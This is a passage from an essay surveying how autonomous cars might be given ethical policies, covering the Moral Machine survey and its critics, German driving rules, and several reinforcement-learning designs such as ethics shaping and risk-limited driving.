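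A car that ignores who is in front of it still follows a policy that somebody has to choose. If the public has no say, the carmaker's engineers and managers will choose it. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, point out that computer scientists often lack the training for such decisions, while ethicists and lawyers seldom learn to state their advice in a form that engineers can program. They want social scientists to measure what the public expects and translate it for engineers. Citizens, or regulators acting for them, would then compare the machines' behaviour with those expectations. Awad and colleagues call this process "society in the loop".

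Another argument is that combining many opinions cancels out individual mistakes. Noothigattu and colleagues quote Conitzer and others, who suggest that the result may be morally better than any one person's judgement. The mathematics goes back to Condorcet in the eighteenth century. If each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of picking the right option, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time, and adding more voters will make it even less reliable. People who share a prejudice also don't err independently, so their mistakes don't cancel out.

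This argument assumes that there is a right answer. That is compatible with the first argument, because a right answer may exist even if nobody can prove what it is. But without an independent way to recognise right answers, nobody can tell whether people's chances of being right about a given kind of dilemma are above or below 50%.

The last argument is practical. Awad and colleagues expect autonomous cars to prevent many deaths, and they worry that a public backlash would delay the cars' adoption. The few crashes involving these cars have received far more news coverage than other crashes, so a single crash in which a car seemed to choose its victim could badly damage public trust. A regulator who knows what people expect can follow their wishes or prepare to explain why it is going against them.

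Noothigattu and colleagues propose a system that would choose only after technical and legal options had run out. Ariel Procaccia, a member of the team, says in The Outline's *What would the average human do?* that the system isn't ready for deployment. He calls it a proof of concept that democracy can help with ethical decisions in AI.

### Can agreement make a choice right?

In the same article, the law professor James Grimmelmann objects that training on the crowd's judgements only makes a system "ethical or unethical in the same way that large numbers of people are". In *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019), the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques similarly argues that a record of what people prefer isn't obviously relevant to what they should prefer. She adds that democracies don't treat majority preference as sufficient, citing the US Constitution's protection of minorities from the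 majority.

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* argues that researchers who use dilemmas to validate a machine's decisions misunderstand what the dilemmas are for. Philosophers traditionally use the trolley problem to test ethical principles against moral intuitions. If most people would divert a trolley but wouldn't push a man in front of it, a philosopher asks which principle could explain the difference and whether it is defensible, a step left out when a car simply copies both answers.

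Etienne goes further in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, calling the approach behind the Moral Machine deeply incompatible with moral investigation. He also considers theories of computational social choice, the study of algorithms for combining preferences, a great danger to democracies. One reason to share his concern is that democratic decisions usually involve public argument, where people can challenge each other's reasons, whereas the Moral Machine recorded millions of clicks without any reasons.

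Procaccia replies that democracy has flaws but works overall, even when people make decisions he disagrees with. This is a good defence of letting the public decide through its institutions, but a weaker one of the Moral Machine, whose visitors selected themselves and didn't know that anyone would use their answers to program a car.

Awad and colleagues agree that policy experts should settle ethical trade-offs, rather than a referendum. Experts might adopt the public's preference, use it to break a tie among themselves, or reject it and explain why. In a footnote, Awad and colleagues say that Moral Machine responses aren't enough on their own to inform how cars are programmed.

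That reply answers the objection by giving up the claim that the crowd should decide. It doesn't defend a system that turns averaged clicks directly into a car's choices, although three of the five researchers behind the reply worked with Noothigattu and Procaccia to build one. The two papers are consistent if the system is only a demonstration, as Procaccia says.

Experts have no obvious claim to moral truth either. In the study by Cecchini and colleagues, when professional ethicists read the stories, they favoured drivers who broke a rule, but when they watched the stories, they favoured drivers who kept it. But a commission has to publish its reasons, so others can find errors in them and the commission can change its mind.

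### Status, sex and age

The Outline asked Procaccia whom his team's system would kill in several simple dilemmas. The system would hit one person to save two, a criminal to save a non-criminal, and a homeless person to save someone with a home.

Jaques considers many such preferences repugnant and doubts that the categories mean anything. A doctor may have abused his patients, and a homeless person may be a war veteran. "Criminal" covers both a person convicted of using marijuana and a mass murderer. Even a perfect description of someone's past would not reveal their future effect on the world. In an example Jaques adapts from the philosopher James Lenman, a kind young doctor saves the life of a man who becomes a new Hitler.

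She also blames the survey for some of the prejudice. When two groups differ only in their occupations or body shapes, a visitor has to choose on that basis or at random, and the pictures suggest that these differences matter. Evidence from earlier sections supports this. Most people chose equal treatment when Bigman and Gray offered it, and Moral Machine visitors asked for equality on the status slider after favouring high-status characters in the dilemmas.

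An engineer can remove those features from the model, but somebody first has to decide that preferring doctors is a prejudice and that preferring larger groups isn't. Nobody can tell this from the clicks, because visitors expressed both preferences the same way. Researchers could improve the survey by asking people directly which features a car should be allowed to consider, though a majority could still approve of an unfair one.

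Germany has already answered part of this question. Big Think notes that the country's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving issued a report in June 2017. According to The Outline, its guidelines require cars to put human lives before those of animals and forbid them from making decisions about people's safety based on age, gender or disability. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the ban on using age conflicts with their data, since the public largely approves of sparing children at the expense of the elderly.

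The 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act, described in the previous section, put a similar ban into law for cases in which a car can't avoid endangering one life or another. The ban would probably rule out the system as Noothigattu and colleagues built it. It applies to exactly the cases that the law otherwise leaves open, so limiting the system to those cases wouldn't help.

A team could refit the model without the forbidden features. Removing age, gender, fitness and status leaves five of the Moral Machine's nine factors, and the German guidelines settle one of those by putting people before animals. The public's answers could still influence how a car weighs the other four: the number of people, illegal crossing, passengers against pedestrians, and swerving. Visitors had only weak preferences on the last two, so their answers would mainly determine how much the number of people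 and illegal crossing count.

Public opinion on illegal crossing also differs between countries that are likely to adopt the cars early. Awad and colleagues looked at the five countries that a 2018 report by the consultancy KPMG ranked as best prepared for them. The preference for sparing people who cross legally was stronger than the world average in the Netherlands and Singapore, and weaker in the United States, Sweden and Britain. They suggest that a rule putting jaywalkers at a disadvantage could be popular in the first two countries and cause anger in the other three. This is speculative, because people in all five countries preferred on average to spare the law-abiding, and a weaker preference for a rule is not evidence that people would be angry about it.

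### From one crash to a general rule

Jaques's main objection would remain even if a survey left out every prejudiced feature. A person who answers a dilemma imagines one crash, but an engineer who programs the answer into a car creates a rule for every crash. She argues that an acceptable choice in a single case can have terrible effects as a rule, and gives several examples:

- **Sparing the young:** In a supermarket car park full of children, cars would keep swerving away from them and into older people, who could no longer shop safely.
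- **Swerving onto the pavement to avoid people in the road:** Walking in the road would become safer than walking on the pavement.
- **Hitting jaywalkers to spare others:** Jaywalking would in effect carry the death penalty.

The objection is much stronger if a preference affects ordinary driving than if cars apply it only in true dilemmas. True dilemmas are probably very rare, so in that case the car park example is exaggerated and older people might hardly notice the difference. In ordinary driving, suppose a car passes between a child and an older person, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being hit. If the car favours the child and moves over slightly, the child's risk falls to 0.5 in a million and the older person's rises to 1.6 in a million (illustrative figures). Nobody would notice this on a single trip, but over ten million such encounters, cars would hit 5 children and 16 older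 people instead of 10 of each.

Jaques recommends asking what kind of world a rule would create. That question brings up options that a dilemma leaves out, such as adding guardrails, improving sightlines and placing crossings where people need them. For the cases that remain, she suggests that choosing at random may be fairer than a law that decides in advance who loses.

Jaques argues against asking people about single crashes, but her argument does not rule out asking them about rules. A survey could show respondents how many people of each kind would be hit in a year under different policies, although they might find such figures hard to judge. Jaques wonders whether someone could make a game about these structural questions that is as much fun as the Moral Machine. In one of their tests, Dong and colleagues also used whole policies as the options, but they generated people's verdicts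 by computer.

### Who votes and who is at risk

The people who answer a survey may not be those who bear the risk. Awad and colleagues give an example that shows why this matters. Suppose conventional cars kill 100 people, and two programs for autonomous cars would each reduce this to 20:

| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
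| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 |

Programs A and B can't be distinguished by counting total deaths. Under A, deaths fall by 81% among passengers and 75% among cyclists. Under B, almost all passengers survive, but cyclists are hardly any safer than before. If people voted in their own interest and most of them travelled by car, B would win.

Better sampling would bring more cyclists into the survey but wouldn't stop passengers from outvoting them. Proportional voting rules and vetoes could give cyclists more influence, but they have the drawbacks described in the section on averaging. Another safeguard is to leave the decision to a regulator with a duty to everyone on the road, as Awad and colleagues would.

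They also use the example to answer the objection that dilemmas are too improbable to deserve much attention. They call the choice between A and B a statistical trolley problem, because it arises from billions of small decisions, such as how much room to leave a cyclist. They concede that answers to simple dilemmas don't solve this problem, but consider those answers a useful starting point. Simple scenarios also make it easier to measure the effect of one factor at a time.

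That starting point is now of doubtful use, because researchers can ask about everyday risk directly. Krügel and Uhl did this by having Germans use a slider to position a car between two other road users. Another objection is that dilemmas distract carmakers from making their cars safer. Awad and colleagues agree that carmakers should concentrate on safety, and want social scientists to run the surveys instead. Some critics also fear that talk of dilemmas frightens people away from autonomous cars. Awad and colleagues tested this in two ways, including an experiment on people's first exposure to such a dilemma, and report no statistical evidence of harm to public attitudes.

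### Learning from what people do

Other designs give surveys less weight or avoid them. An early one, ethics shaping, learns from people's ordinary behaviour. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, assume that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are trying to do. The designer then only needs to write a reward for the task, and the agent learns ethics from recorded human behaviour.

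During training, their method compares how likely the agent is to take an action with how likely people are to take it in the same situation:

- If people almost never take the action and the agent takes it more often than they do, the agent gets a penalty.
- If people nearly always take it and the agent takes it less often, the agent gets a bonus for taking it.
- Otherwise, the reward stays the same.

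The size of the penalty or bonus depends on how much the agent's behaviour differs from people's. The designer sets the thresholds for "almost never" and "nearly always".

Wu and Lin tested this in three small simulations. In one, a robot fetched milk by crossing a room of 100 squares with sixteen babies in it, five of them crying. With ethics shaping, the robot stepped on fewer babies and comforted more of the crying ones. It comforted more babies than the simulated people it learned from did, because they reacted only to babies next to them, while the robot planned its whole route.

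The other two simulations involved driving. In one, the car hit far fewer injured cats than a car trained without ethics shaping, with no significant change in collisions with other cars. In the other, it picked up more elderly people stranded in traffic but earned a slightly lower task reward.

Wu and Lin generated all of the behaviour from rules they had written themselves, so none of it came from real people. In the cat simulation, their imaginary drivers gave avoiding cats priority over avoiding other cars, which few people would want in a real car. The simulations therefore show that the method can pass on a rule contained in the data, but they give no evidence that ordinary human behaviour contains good rules.

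On real roads, the method could teach a car drivers' bad habits. Suppose 80% of drivers exceed the speed limit on a certain road and the designer sets the threshold for "nearly always" at 70%. A car that usually keeps to the limit would then get a bonus for speeding. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, make the general point that learning from people's behaviour matches an agent to their habits but doesn't guarantee that it is ethical.

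Their own design starts from explicit norms. The agent has one reward for its task and another for acting ethically, and an algorithm combines them so that the best policy puts ethics first. In their example, an agent finds rubbish blocking its path. It can quickly throw the rubbish aside, which may hurt someone, or take longer to carry it safely to a bin. An agent trained on the combined reward should learn to use the bin.

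The design also distinguishes between what an agent must do and what is merely praiseworthy. A driver who stops to help at someone else's accident may deserve praise without having had a duty to stop. Forced-choice surveys can't make this distinction because they only record which option people prefer.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues leave the choice of moral theory to others and study how to get an agent to follow it. They assume the agent can always behave ethically, but in a dilemma every action violates a norm against causing harm. Their guarantee therefore doesn't apply to dilemmas unless someone adds a norm for choosing between harms, which makes the design better suited to preventing dilemmas than to resolving them.

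### Limiting everyone's risk

Li and Okhrin train the car to keep the risk to everyone nearby low, without asking the public whom to spare. They estimate the risk that each manoeuvre creates, again by multiplying the probability of a collision by the expected harm.

A person's expected harm depends on how suddenly the crash would change their speed. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 80 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the formula gives a change in speed of about 9.5 metres per second for the pedestrian and 0.5 for the car. Nearly all of the harm therefore falls on the pedestrian, so taking expected harm into account favours protecting pedestrians even without a rule that favours them.

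The car must then weigh the risks to different people. Li and Okhrin's cost combines three principles, each with its own weight:

cost = w₁ × average risk + w₂ × average difference in risk between pairs of road users + w₃ × (worst possible harm)^γ

The last term does not depend on how likely the worst harm is. The parameter γ, which is at least 1, sets how sensitive the cost is to that harm; it is not the discount rate from the first section. The table compares two invented manoeuvres with the same worst possible harm.

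| | Risk to car | Risk to cyclist | Risk to van | Average risk | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the risk | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Put it on the cyclist | 0 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.030 |

The second manoeuvre creates less risk overall, so it is better if only the average risk counts, but the first is better if equality gets more than a sixth of the weight given to the average. Physics and crash data can't determine that weight, so the designers have to decide how much extra risk to accept to avoid concentrating it on one person.

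Training sets a fixed limit on the total expected value of this cost instead of subtracting the cost from the reward. The agent learns to drive quickly and smoothly while staying below that limit. The algorithm increases the penalty on the cost when the total is over the limit and reduces it when the total is under. If training succeeds, the expected total therefore stays within the limit, however large the reward for progress is.

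The choice of limit affects how much risk the car poses to others. In the simulated tests on recorded traffic described in the previous section, that risk averaged 0.071 under the strictest of three limits and 0.099 under the loosest. In one test, the car was behind a cyclist on a two-lane road, and the opposite lane was congested. Agents trained without the full method tried to overtake through a narrow gap, while Li and Okhrin's car stayed behind the cyclist.

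Li and Okhrin also conclude that considering other people makes a car safer for its own passengers. At the two stricter limits, the car that considered others faced less risk than a "selfish" version trained to consider only its own risk (0.029 against 0.041 at the strictest). But at the loosest limit, the selfish version faced less risk (0.025 against 0.031). These differences are small compared with the variation between scenarios, so they are weak evidence for a general rule.

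Some moral judgements also entered through the ordinary driving reward. The "ethical" cost treats all road users equally, but the reward subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It also subtracts 15 for leaving the road, so it penalises driving onto an empty verge as much as hitting a pedestrian. The risk limit may prevent the agent from acting on that comparison, but a public consultation that covered only the "ethical" cost would miss it.

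The harm formulas come from an earlier path planner, probably that of Geisslinger and colleagues (2023). As Li and Okhrin describe it, the planner compares possible paths by total risk, protection for the worst-off, equal treatment, responsibility, and a limit on the risk to any one person. It weights these measures according to regional guidelines. Li and Okhrin say such methods offer verifiable safety guarantees but often need careful tuning.

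Such a planner could choose between programs A and B in the earlier example. A measure of deaths in the worse-affected group would favour A, which has 15 to B's 19. But the measure of responsibility raises the problem of jaywalkers again, since someone has to decide how much extra risk a car may impose on a person who broke a rule. Whoever writes the regional guidelines could consult the public on these weights. People would then set general principles instead of choosing victims, which is closer to what Jaques recommends.

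### Learning rules from a judge

Dargasz argues that rewards tend to favour consequentialist moral theories, because a reward scores an action by the value of its results. Her delivery robot, described earlier, instead learns rules and their order of priority from a judge's feedback.

The robot doesn't know all of these rules at first. Suppose it passes a drowning person because it has no rule about rescue. A moral judge tells it that it had a reason to help, and the robot adds the missing rule, which then applies whenever someone is in the water. One part of the software blocks forbidden actions, such as pushing someone off the bridge, and another, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, carries out required ones, such as the rescue.

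In Dargasz's first experiments, a robot in a small simulated world with a bridge learned rules from feedback and acted on them. The feedback came from a program with fixed rules, so the experiments don't show how the robot would cope with people who contradict themselves or each other. Dargasz also acknowledges that the system neglects consequences and their probabilities. This is a serious gap for a car, which rarely knows whether a manoeuvre will hurt someone. A rule against endangering pedestrians would stop all traffic unless it specified how much danger was too much.

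A list of rules is easier to inspect than a set of averaged weights. If the car does something wrong, investigators can find the rule it followed and ask whether that rule was right. But the priorities among the rules still depend on the judge. Dargasz describes a robot that has learned to put rescue first and pushes someone off a bridge to reach a drowning person, which she considers arguably justifiable. A judge who ranked the duty not to push people above rescue would train an equally consistent robot that leaves the drowning person in the water.

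Someone must therefore decide whose moral judgements the vehicle should follow. Dargasz suggests a designated moral authority, such as a group of the system's stakeholders. For a car, those stakeholders would include passengers, pedestrians and cyclists. They may disagree about which rule should take priority, but unlike Moral Machine visitors, they could hear each other's reasons before answering.
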